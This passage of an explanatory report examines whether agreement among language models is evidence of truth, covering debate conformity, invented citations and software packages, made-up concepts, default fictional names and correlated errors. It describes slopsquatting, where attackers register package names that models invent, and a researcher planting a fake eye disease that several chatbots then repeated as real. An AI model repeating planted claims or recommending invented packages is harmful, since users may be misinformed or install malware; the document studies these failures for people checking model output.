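Corrections can outnumber new errors. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Teams of different models overturned 64% of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 43% for teams of identical models. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange of answers.

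Hao and colleagues separated the influence of other participants from the effect of reconsidering by looking at 3,277 answers that GPT-4o had kept when asked to reconsider alone. When given the other copies' answers without their reasons, it switched to one of them in 960 cases (29%). Of these switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

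Adding reasons to the answers did not make the influence more accurate. The reasons led GPT-4o to switch in another 487 cases where the bare answers had not, with 146 corrections and 166 new errors. Over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote after full discussion was right 77.35% of the time, the same as after the copies had reconsidered alone.

The number of participants who favour an answer strongly affects the result. Hao and colleagues also showed GPT-4o four prepared answers and varied how many were correct. Its accuracy was 14.0% with one correct answer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

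A model that is right but outnumbered may therefore switch to the wrong answer. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured this with copies of Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. In ordinary debate, participants in a wrong minority joined a correct majority 79% of the time, but those in a correct minority joined a wrong majority 42% of the time. A modified procedure that adjusts how much participants influence each other reduced the 42% to 18%.

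### Agreement reached after discussion

Once models have read each other's answers, their agreement is no longer independent evidence. The birth-year example shows how much evidence can be lost this way. When the models answered separately, they agreed on 90% of true years and 2.5% of invented ones, a likelihood ratio of 36.

Suppose the checking model now reads the target's answer and, whenever its own differs, adopts the target's 30% of the time, close to the rate for GPT-4o. The chances of agreement become

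true year: 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.93

invented year: 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.30 = 0.3175

The ratio falls to 2.9, which lowers the probability that an agreed year is true from 97% to 75%, starting from even odds. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) warns that a discussion can end with every participant supporting the same wrong answer, so unanimity doesn't remove the problem.

Discussion between models may bring out a good argument and correct an error, so the final answer is not necessarily worse than the first ones. But if the models gave different years at first, that disagreement still matters after they agree, and a user should keep the original answers to see how the agreement came about.

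### The order of questions

A user should ask questions that need independent answers before revealing one model's answer to another. To check where Lamport received his doctorate, the user would first ask several models in separate conversations, without mentioning Brandeis or Berkeley. If the claim is about something that may not exist, such as the Peterson interaction, the first question should be whether it exists.

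Neutral questions about related details come next, such as the year of the doctorate or the name of the supervisor. Asking them in new conversations is safer than asking them in one continuous exchange, where the model can see its earlier claim. *LM vs LM* uses a continuous exchange.

Challenges and discussion come last, after the user has saved the models' separate answers. The user can then show the models any conflicting answers and ask for reasons, preferably ones that can be checked by hand. If a model withdraws a claim, it helps to challenge it in the same words on a few facts the user knows are true. If it withdraws those just as readily, its retraction is not evidence against the original claim.

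## Do different models invent the same references and software packages?

Comparing different models' answers should work well for catching invented references to scientific papers. A birth year may have only 40 plausible values, but a ten-word title has far more, so two models that invent titles independently should almost never produce the same one. Software packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download by name, should be harder to check this way because their names are short and follow conventions.

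### References that several models give

In a 2026 audit, a researcher asked ten commercial models for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, biomedicine, climate science and artificial intelligence. Half of the requests were for the most influential papers on a topic and half for recent advances, and every model answered each request three times. The models were mostly small or mid-range members of families such as GPT, Claude and Llama, and had no web access. The researcher told them to list at least eight papers and to cite only those they were confident existed. A program then searched for all 69,557 references in the databases Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

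It found a match for 58.3% of them, ranging from 43.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 88.6% for GPT-5-mini. Titles that more than one model gave did much better:

| Number of models that gave the title | Share that matched a real work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 87.4% |
| 3 | 91.8% |
| 4 | 92.1% |
| 5 or more | 97% |

Taken together, titles from three or more models matched 95.6% of the time. The audit's abstract gives the threshold as "more than 3" models, but the results and conclusions give it as three or more. The abstract also has "more than 2" repetitions where the results have two or more, so "more than" in the abstract evidently means "at least".

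Requiring three models to give the same title raises the match rate from about 58% to 95.6%, a factor of about 1.6, and most of the gain comes from the second model. The 58% covers all the titles a single model gives, including those that other models would also give. Titles that only one model gave matched 16.5% of the time. The 95.6% is 5.8 times that rate, but this ratio overstates the improvement over asking a single model.

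Repetition by one model worked about as well as agreement between two models. Titles that a model gave in at least two of its three runs matched 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for titles it gave only once.

### When a database finds no match

These rates depend on what counts as a match. The program scored how closely each title resembled the nearest one in the databases and accepted scores of 80 or more. Lowering the threshold to 65 would reduce the unmatched share from 41.7% to 17.4% overall, and from 56.8% to 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The audit calls the titles between the two thresholds "probable real". That label seems too generous, because a separate automated check identified only about 10% of all the unmatched references as real. Many of the rest may be garbled versions of real titles, which a reader might still be able to trace.

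Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, use a third label for doubtful cases. Their program compares each reference with records from Crossref and Semantic Scholar and scores the closest one:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t, a, y and v measure agreement on the title, authors, year and venue, each from 0 to 1. The program labels a reference "existing" if it scores at least 0.85, "fabricated" if it scores below 0.60, and "unresolved" in between. A reference with a paper's exact title, year and venue but entirely wrong authors scores 0.80, so the program labels it "unresolved" even though the paper exists.

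Zhao and colleagues checked 100 of the program's labels by hand. Of the 35 references labeled "unresolved", 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 remained undecided. The other two labels were more reliable. Of the 32 references labeled "existing", 31 were real, and of the 33 labeled "fabricated", 29 were fabricated and 2 were real. A clear failure to match is therefore strong evidence of fabrication, but not proof.

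### What a consensus rule throws away

A rule that keeps only titles given by three or more models discards every title given by only two, although 87.4% of those matched a real work. Among titles given by a single model, it discards about one real title for every five unmatched ones. We can use the audit's totals to estimate roughly how many real works such rules lose.

Repetition is the easier case. Let x be the number of references that a model gave in only one of its three runs. These failed to match 71.4% of the time and the others 11.1% of the time, and 29,028 references failed in all:

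0.714x + 0.111(69,557 − x) = 29,028

This makes x about 35,300, of which 28.6%, or about 10,100, were real. The other 34,200 references were to works that a model named two or three times, so they cover 11,400 to 17,100 different works, of which 10,100 to 15,200 were real. A rule that kept only repeated references would therefore have lost 40% to 50% of the real works that the models named.

The same reasoning works for agreement between models. Counting each title once per model leaves about 49,000 entries, of which nearly 27,000 had no match. Titles given by only one model had no match 83.5% of the time, compared with at most 12.6% for titles given by two or more. Together, these figures imply that about 29,000 entries were titles that only one model gave, and about 4,800 of those were real. The remaining 20,000 entries were titles given by at least two models, so they contain at most 10,000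 different titles, of which about 8,700 were real.

By this estimate, at least roughly a third of the real works each came from only one model, so any consensus rule would have excluded them. The figure is approximate because it assumes that few titles recur across topics and that the published rates apply evenly.

A consensus list probably leaves out the less famous works. The confirmed references in the audit were already well known, with a median of between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with medians of between 50 and 100 for the four fields. Works that several models name have probably appeared even more often in training text, so a consensus list would favour famous papers further.

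Recent and specialised work would be affected most. When Zhao and colleagues restricted requests to recent years, the share of references their program could confirm fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. In the ten-model audit, half of the references in structural engineering had no match, compared with about a quarter in artificial intelligence. The researcher suggests this is because structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals, which leave fewer traces online.

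### How much two models' lists overlap

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two lists. It is the number of items that appear in both, divided by the number of different items that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two models each list eight papers and have three in common, the lists contain 13 different papers, so the index is 3/13, or 0.23. The index ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Most pairs of models in the audit scored between 0.15 and 0.25. For lists of equal length, about 26% to 40% of each model's titles would then also appear in the other's list.

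The low overlap doesn't by itself show that models invent different references. Two models that named only real papers could also produce lists with little overlap, because each chooses a few papers from a large literature. A difference in list length also limits how high the index can be. If one model lists four papers and the other lists the same four plus four more, the index is only 0.5.

The match rates are better evidence that different models invent different titles. By the estimate above, no more than about 6% of the unmatched titles came from more than one model. The lists from related models overlapped more, with an index of 0.540 for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, so each is a less independent check on the other.

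### Invented software packages

Programmers install packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code often recommend packages, some of which do not exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models and found that 19.7% of the 2.23 million package names were missing from the registries. There were 205,474 different invented names.

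In the Python tests, 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one model, even though the 16 models included several from the same families. But individual models often repeated their own inventions. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each on the same model. The invented name reappeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%.

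A self-consistency check would therefore have passed many of these package names. By contrast, only 5% to 7% of the unmatched reference titles came back in a second or third run, by the earlier estimate. The package names had more chances to recur, with ten runs instead of three, but the difference also fits the idea that longer strings vary more. A package name may have only a few plausible forms, so a model can produce the same one every time.

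The 81% also makes agreement on invented names look rarer than it is, because a name that one model produced once counts as much as one that many models produce repeatedly. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in their answers, 2,282 different names in total. All five models invented 104 of these names, and exactly four invented another 128.

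Those 104 names are under 5% of the distinct invented names, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 times that a model gave an invented name, or 42%. The Jaccard index for the models' invented names averaged 0.219, about the same as for the reference lists, even though the reference lists also contained real papers, which different models would be expected to have in common. The closest pair, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, had 344 invented names in common out of 1,005.

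The figures from both studies show that models' inventions are far from independent, but they don't measure the chance that two models will invent the same package when asked the same question. Both studies pooled names over thousands of prompts, so two models may have produced the same name in answer to different requests.

Of the 104 shared names, 54 differ from a real package by a single character. Others come from extending a naming convention too far. For example, the web framework Ember includes a module called @ember/service in its main package, but models tell users to install it separately. Churilov suggests that models also learn informal names from the same tutorials and documentation.

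The question can also supply the invented name. In *Refusing the Impossible*, a 2026 study of invented code, 16 of 17 models went along with a prompt asking for help with dotenv-vault-lite, an npm package that does not exist. Their agreement was not evidence that the package existed, because the prompt had given them the name.

Asking a model whether a package exists may work better than asking it for code again. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models, "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" GPT-4 Turbo sorted real from invented names with a precision and recall of 0.91 for other models' names and 0.89 for its own. GPT-3.5 scored 0.78 for other models' names and 0.82 for its own. The change of question seems to have helped, but having a different model check the names made little difference. CodeLlama did worse because it called most packages valid.

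### How often current models invent references

The best recent figures come from Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without web search. They then searched four databases for every title the models gave and reviewed possible matches by hand.

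| Result | Share of 24,518 responses |
|---|---|
| No paper with that title found | 55.4% |
| Real paper, with an identifier that leads to it | 30.9% |
| Real paper, but no identifier that leads to it | 12.0% |
| Model declined to give a reference | 1.7% |

The sample includes old and very small models. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests. Among the requests it answered, 21.3% of the references were fabricated. The small model Ministral 3B had the highest rate, 98.4%.

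Models often gave a real title with false details. Among references with a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the list of authors was right only 51.7% of the time. Models typically gave the correct first author and invented the others. Even when two models name the same paper, the authors they list may be wrong, so a user who needs the full reference has to check each part. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got every part right in only 54.6% of its responses.

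In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was an invented one from a published paper. The models almost never reproduced it. Their titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the missing one, on a scale of 0 to 1, and only 0.1% of their identifiers matched. This fits the idea that models tend to invent different references, although Topaz and colleagues did not compare the models' inventions with one another.

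### Agreement or a catalogue

A catalogue, when one exists, is usually a better check than asking other models. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, point out that a reference either leads to a real work with compatible authors or does not, whereas judging a technical claim often takes an expert. A lookup does not always give an answer, as Zhao and colleagues' undecided cases show, but their "existing" label was right 97% of the time, about as often as agreement among three models in the ten-model audit. A lookup can also confirm a real paper that only one model named, and supply the correct authors.

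Several systems now include the lookup. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* describes CiteAudit, which splits citation checking among five AI agents, starting with one that extracts the bibliographic details from a PDF. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools and found almost no false ones. Tools such as Elicit and Consensus retrieve real papers first and use ordinary code to verify each citation. Some of the remaining errors are small mistakes in the details. The others are real papers cited for claims they do not support, which can be found only by reading the paper.

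Lookups also go wrong when the catalogue is out of date or the program looks for the wrong thing. Churilov first used package lists from 2025 and reported 127 names that all five models invented. After he checked the live registries and corrected other errors, 104 remained. Twenty-six of the names he removed came from correct code where a module had a different name from its package. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that the rate of invented packages across eight models was 24.7%, but would have been 32.3% if the count had included modules that come with the programming language and so have no registry entry.

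Finding a package in the registry doesn't show that its code is safe. An attacker can find out which names models invent and register malicious code under them, a practice called slopsquatting. Spracklen and colleagues therefore consider checking names against the registry an ineffective defence. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Agreement between models offers no protection against this. A name that five models invent is especially useful to an attacker, because one registration can reach the users of all five.

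Agreement between models still helps a reader decide which references to look up first. In the ten-model audit, five out of six titles that only one model gave had no match, so it makes sense to check those first when the list is long. Agreement can also help when a lookup is inconclusive, or when no catalogue covers the material, as with internal reports. But works missing from catalogues are often rare in training text too, so a second model's failure to mention one is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

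## Models that agree about things that do not exist

A reader can look up a paper or a software package, but no catalogue lists every concept in physics or psychology, so someone who meets an unfamiliar concept may ask several models about it. *Shared Imagination*, the study by Zhou and colleagues that the Peterson interaction comes from, found that models often choose the same answer even when the concept does not exist and their answers should vary.

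### Questions about made-up concepts

The study used 13 models from 2023 and 2024, in the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families. Each model wrote multiple-choice questions on 17 college subjects, with four options and a key, the option it chose as correct. For each subject, the model wrote 20 direct questions, each time making up a concept and asking about it as if it were real. For another 20, it first wrote a textbook paragraph about a made-up concept and then a question that the paragraph would answer. This gave 13 × 17 × 40 = 8,840 questions.

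All 13 models then answered the questions in new conversations, with the options in random order and without the paragraphs. In the paper's example, the options for the Peterson interaction are proton and electron, neutrino and neutron, up quark and down quark, and electron and positron. The answer counted as correct is neutrino and neutron. None of the options is true, so the score only measures how often the answering model agrees with the writing model.

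When the models answered, they matched the key 54% of the time on direct questions and 86% of the time on paragraph-based ones, compared with 25% for random guessing. They answered 89% of the direct questions and 98% of the paragraph-based ones. Claude 3 Opus refused most often, answering 44% of the direct questions and 87% of the paragraph-based ones.

Models agreed with one another almost as often as with themselves. In an average of the paper's results for each pair of models, a model matched its own answer key on 57% of direct questions and another model's key on 53%. On paragraph-based questions, it matched its own key about as often as another model's.

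At these rates, agreement would be weak evidence that an answer is true. Suppose two models agree on 90% of true answers, as in the birth-year example. If they also agree on 54% of invented ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.54, or about 1.7, and agreement raises the probability that an answer is true from 50% to about 63%. If they agree on 86% of invented ones, agreement raises it only to 51%.

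### Clues in the options

However, the wording of a multiple-choice question can reveal the answer. One question described a company with a high rate of "Flibulation", and only the correct option mentioned Flibulation. Another asked what reduces the correlations in entangled quantum systems, and one of the options was "Quantum entanglement dampening".

To see how much such clues could help a reader, Zhou and colleagues guessed the answers to 340 of the questions themselves. They also found that, for most of the models that wrote the questions, the answer marked correct was the longest option in more than half of the paragraph-based questions. Length was little help on direct questions.

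Another possibility was that the key sounded the most natural. To test this, the researchers gave four open models the questions without the options, computed each option's perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model), and picked the option with the lowest perplexity.

| How the answer was chosen | Direct questions | Paragraph-based questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | 25% |
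| The researchers' own guesses | 35% | 55% |
| Option with the lowest perplexity | 32–34% | 49–56% |
| Models from before ChatGPT | 23–27% | 24–30% |
| Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B before instruction training | 48% | 82% |
| The 13 models | 54% | 86% |

None of these clues is enough alone, but the study didn't test them together. They probably explain part of the difference between the two kinds of question, because the researchers' own score was also 20 points higher on paragraph-based questions.

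The match rate also depends on the subject. When models wrote questions about invented stories instead of concepts, it was 54% for direct questions and only 58% for questions based on a story the model had written out. One question asked what message was hidden in an antique locket. A concept's name and description can suggest how it works, but the message in a locket could be almost anything.

When a model wrote five questions in a row, other models chose its intended answers more often for the later questions than for the earlier ones. They also matched its answers more often on longer questions than on shorter ones. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a model's inventions become more predictable to other models as it writes.

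### Why older models did not agree

The models from before ChatGPT included GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, so size alone does not explain their low scores. Instruction training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests, does not explain them either, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did nearly as well without it. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is that newer models learn from larger and more similar collections of text. Google searches found nothing relevant for over 90% of the concepts, so the models can't simply have memorised them. Instead, the models seem to extend what they have learned in similar ways.

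This explanation is plausible, but the comparison with older models is weaker than it looks, because those models may have been bad at multiple-choice questions in general. Testing them on real questions of the same form would have helped to show whether they did not invent the same things or were just bad at the format.

### Answers without a list of options

The most relevant part of the study is a smaller test in which models answered in their own words, as they would in an ordinary cross-model check, instead of choosing from four options. The four GPT models answered questions from all 13 writers, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100. It gave 100 to answers equivalent to the key, 50 to those equivalent to a wrong option, and close to 0 to those unlike any option. The average score was about 40 for direct questions and 61 for paragraph-based ones.

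Because of the half marks, these averages don't show how many answers matched the key. If GPT-4o had given only scores of 100, 50 and 0, an average of 61 could mean that 61% of the answers matched the key and the rest matched nothing, or that 22% matched the key and 78% matched wrong options. For direct questions, the share that matched the key could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

The answering models and the judge also all came from one family. The answering models' agreement did extend to questions from other families, with scores of about 34 on direct questions by GPT models and 42 on those by Claude models. But the study did not compare the models' free answers with one another, as a user would. It shows that models can often pick out each other's inventions from a list, but not how often they produce the same invention without one.

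### Asking whether the thing exists

A model may answer a question about a nonexistent entity even when it can identify the entity as made up. GPT-4 Turbo answered every direct question when it had only four answer options. When Zhou and colleagues added a fifth option saying that the concept did not exist, the model chose it 90% of the time.

On average, the 13 models chose the fifth option for 59% of direct questions but only 28% of paragraph-based ones. When they were then shown the invented paragraphs and asked whether each described a real concept, they correctly said no 55% of the time, about twice as often as they had chosen the fifth option for the paragraph-based questions.

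The direct question seems to have helped, but the models also had a whole paragraph to judge instead of one question. The test included only invented paragraphs, so a model that always answered no would have scored 100%. Scores ranged from 0% for Mistral 7B to 80% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested abstention on a much larger scale, with 21 models and more than 62,000 nonexistent terms and entities. Their program builds the terms by recombining parts of real ones. For instance, it turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" by replacing "nuclear" with a blend of "enteric" and "macromolecule". It kept only combinations with no exact match in 2.3 trillion tokens of text.

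Six small open models took the full test. They failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether an invented concept existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. This supports asking about existence first. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model says yes for 90% of real but obscure concepts and also defines 90% of them. A yes would then be 0.90/0.162 = 5.6 times as likely for a real concept as for an invented one, while a definition would be only 2.7 times as likely.

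The test may count some reasonable answers as failures, because Jung and Gonen treat any information about a nonexistent concept as a hallucination. One of the test's invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model could sensibly explain what the phrase would mean.

The models differed far more from one another than the two averages suggest. Google's Gemma 3-12B failed to abstain 73.3% of the time, and Llama 3.1-8B only 7.3%. Even if Gemma also failed on every question that Llama did, Llama abstained on at least 90% of the questions for which Gemma invented an answer. A checking model that abstains can therefore expose a false premise that another model would elaborate on.

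A model's abstention does not prove that a concept is invented, because models that abstained often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. A user can estimate how strongly an abstention suggests that a concept is invented by asking the same model about a few similarly obscure real concepts.

Newer or larger models are not always better at declining to answer questions about things that do not exist. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen found that larger, reasoning and specialised models often abstained less than small general-purpose ones. Gemini 2.5, Google's leading series in 2025, also failed to abstain on some nonexistent concepts, especially when the question assumed that they existed. However, *PhantomBench* measures only whether models abstain, not whether those that answer give the same details.

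### Default names for invented people

Names are a useful test of whether models invent the same things, because a model inventing a scientist has thousands of plausible names to choose from. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked nine versions of Claude, ten of GPT and one of Gemini to invent experts. Each set of 30 prompts covered different fields and formats, such as a biography of a marine biologist or a plausible name for a cancer researcher.

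The models strongly favoured certain names, but the favourites differed by model family. Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" for 28 of the 30 prompts that asked for one person. Claude Sonnet 4 used "Elena Vasquez" for 20, and the most frequent GPT default, "Elara Voss", was used for 7.

This difference matters for cross-checking. Two runs of Gemini would both produce Aris Thorne about 87% of the time (0.93 × 0.93). Suppose instead that Gemini uses Elena Vasquez 1% of the time and Claude uses Aris Thorne 1% of the time, which are invented figures. A run of each would then agree on one of these two names only 1.6% of the time:

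0.93 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.67 = 0.016

Repeating the question to Gemini would make Aris Thorne look like a fact, while asking Claude would probably expose the name as an invention.

Defaults also change between versions of the same model. Elena Vasquez appeared for 20 of 30 prompts with Claude Sonnet 4 but only 2 with Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. The decline was uneven, since the name appeared for 9 prompts with Opus 4.5, released after Sonnet 4.5. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline to deliberate suppression by the developer, but other changes in training could have had the same effect. With 30 prompts per version, a difference of a few responses also means little.

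Some names also came in pairs. When the prompts asked for two people, Elena Vasquez often appeared with "Marcus Chen". Over the nine Claude versions, the paper's percentages correspond to 26 responses with both names, compared with about 13 if each version had chosen the two names independently. So if two answers already agree on Elena Vasquez, their agreement on Marcus Chen as her colleague may add little evidence, because it may come from the same habit of pairing the names.

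### Invented people with real records

These names have spread into places where readers expect facts. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* reports that a company that sold AI-generated medical research listed an Elena Vasquez as its founder. The fact-checking site Snopes traced a false statement about a dead nurse to an "executive director Dr. Elena Vasquez" who does not exist. Real people also have this name, so the name alone doesn't prove a person is invented.

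Brzozowski and Chung also searched Zenodo, a research archive run by the physics laboratory CERN. They found 1,655 records attributed to two journals with no entry in Crossref, the main registry of scholarly publications. The records had publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but Zenodo had registered 99% of them in March and April 2026.

Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, even though the researchers searched by journal and not by name, but she appears on only 77 of the records, or fewer than 5%. The next most frequent authors, such as Liam Chen (74 records) and Sofia Jensen (48), were not default names in the tests of the models. The records are strong evidence of mass-produced papers, but most of them are not evidence of the default names.

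Such records make looking a person up a less reliable check. Each has a working identifier, so a search for Elena Vasquez can lead to a paper that seems to confirm she exists. Checking the journal as well would reveal the problem.

They could also make models' inventions more alike. Brzozowski told 404 Media that the names may stop identifying particular models as this text enters every model's training data. If so, model families would differ less in the names they invent, and cross-checking names between families would become less useful.

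### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Another name, "Elias Thorne", seems at first to have spread across all the families. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reports that the software engineer Daniel May noticed it in 2026. He asked Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini for a story, and they often began with similar tales of lighthouses, clockmakers or explorers. The name has also appeared in self-published books on Amazon, on YouTube and on fake news sites.

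In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) of Cornell University collected 20,000 stories from four models, using five simple prompts such as "Write a story." Of these, 88.3% contained at least one word from the same set of 11. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories and the name "Elias" in 26.5%.

The totals don't show the large difference between names and settings. The table below gives appearances per million words for each model and for a collection of novels from 2007 to 2021.

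| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B Thinking | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |

The name Elias appears mainly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's, and Elara in those of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The lighthouse appears in stories from all four models, so two models would be more likely to invent the same setting than the same name for the hero. The study extracted only first names, so it doesn't show how often different models produce the full name Elias Thorne.

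A model would not learn to prefer these words from novels and web text, where they are rare. Hamilton and Mimno examined OLMo's training data, which is public, and found that only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the later stages of training contained any of the 11 words. The words were more common in the stages that train the model on preferred answers than in the stage that trains it on example conversations. They suspect that this training favours stories without adult content or copyrighted characters, but they have not tested this.

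Models' stories resemble each other in more than individual words. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), human judges compared stories that people and models wrote from the same prompts. They found the models' stories more alike than the human ones, especially when the same model had written them. Raising the temperature did little to reduce the similarity, so it may not reveal that a detail is only a default.

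### Fiction on request and false answers

All the prompts in *The Ghost Couple* asked for fictional people, and all those in the Cornell study asked for stories. A model that answers "Elena Vasquez" or "Elias" in these tests has done what the user wanted. Neither study measured how often the same names appear when a user asks a factual question.

*Shared Imagination* is closer to the problem of fabricated details. The writing models were told to make things up, but the answering models were given what looked like an ordinary exam question, and by choosing an option they treated the concept as real.

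A model with a rich imagination is not necessarily unreliable about facts. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) scored imagination and hallucination in the same texts by 79 models. Most of the kinds of imagination it measured were associated with less hallucination. A model's habits in fiction therefore hint at which details it might invent in a factual answer, but they are a poor guide to how often it will do so.

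### Which inventions coincide

Models agree most easily when the question limits their answers, for example to four options. Without a list of options, models from different families can still give the same general features, such as a lighthouse or the idea that a physical interaction involves particles.

Names, including package names that follow a convention, are a mixed case, because one model may constantly repeat a name while models from another family use a different one. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of the programming language Rust, found that 55% of the invented items involving modules, which are named parts of a package, came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other invented items.

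*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the ten-model audit of references, suggests that long, exact strings such as paper titles match least often across models. But a single model can still repeat a long string many times. In the Cornell study, 56% of Claude's stories had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

A user who compares models from different families should ask open-ended questions about details that the wording does not suggest. For the Peterson interaction, the user could ask which paper first described it as well as which particles it involves.

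## The same wrong answer from models trained on the same data

Models from different families often invent different names, but many false answers come from false claims in the text that the models learned from or look up. Several models can then repeat the same false claim, and comparing their answers will make it look confirmed.

### Four routes to a shared error

Shared mistakes probably come most often from overlapping web text. Developers take much of their training text from the same public web, so a mistake that appears on thousands of pages will reach most models. Models probably learned the popular version of the bus-seat story this way.

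Two models can also share a base model, since a developer may build several products on one model or publish it for others to train further. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Only one of the two can process images, but it appears to build on a close relative of the other.

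Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. The new model can pick up the older one's mistakes and the names it tends to use, even if the two come from different companies. Outsiders can't easily detect this. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They know of no published connection between the two. The match could come from training on copied output or from building both models on the same base model.

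Finally, chatbots with web search may find the same false page and repeat it, whatever data they were trained on. False claims reach chatbots fastest this way, because a search engine can pick up a page within days, while training a new model takes months.

### Bixonimania, a planted disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would repeat it. Its supposed symptoms were sore, discoloured eyelids from too much blue light. According to Smithsonian Magazine, her team published two blog posts on Medium and two reports on a preprint server, where researchers post studies before peer review.

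The reports contained obvious clues for human readers that the disease was fake. According to Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI*, they included thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy for her work aboard the USS Enterprise and listed the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder. Even the disease's name was a clue, because "mania" is a psychiatric term that no real eye condition would use.

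Four chatbots nevertheless treated the disease as real:

| Chatbot | What it told users |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Bixonimania is an intriguing and relatively rare condition |
| Google Gemini | Blue light causes it, and sufferers should see an eye doctor |
| Perplexity | It affects one person in 90,000 |
| ChatGPT | Users who described the symptoms might have it |

A user who asked all four would have found that they agreed the disease exists and did not contradict each other about its cause or how common it is.

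The dates suggest that at least one answer came from web search. To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, only weeks after the first posts, which is too soon for most models to have learned the word in training. Experts cited in Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* also say that the answers depend on the question's wording and on what a system pulls from the web. The press reports don't show whether the other three chatbots got the word from search or training. They also don't list any chatbots that rejected the disease, so the case shows that chatbots can agree on a false answer, but not how often they do.

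Looking the disease up would have helped only a careful reader. A search would have found the preprints and, for a time, a paper in the medical journal Cureus that cited one of them. The journal retracted the paper after the magazine Nature asked about it. A reader could have caught the error by opening the preprints or by noticing that nobody had mentioned the disease before March 2024. When several chatbots agree about something unfamiliar, it helps to ask each for its source. If they all cite the same page, their agreement is no stronger evidence than that page alone.

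About a month after Nature published its report in April 2026, the Hindustan Times columnist asked ChatGPT about bixonimania. ChatGPT replied that it did not recognise the term and that the term might be a typo or a joke.

### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues took published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, websites that rank models by their test scores. The company Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong.

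Leaving out the correct answers matters because two good models agree most of the time simply by being right. If both models choose at random among the k − 1 wrong answers to a question with k options, they match 1/(k − 1) of the time. This chance level is one in three for Helm's four options and one in nine for the ten options of most Hugging Face questions. When both models were wrong, the average pair matched 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face, and nearly every pair was above chance.

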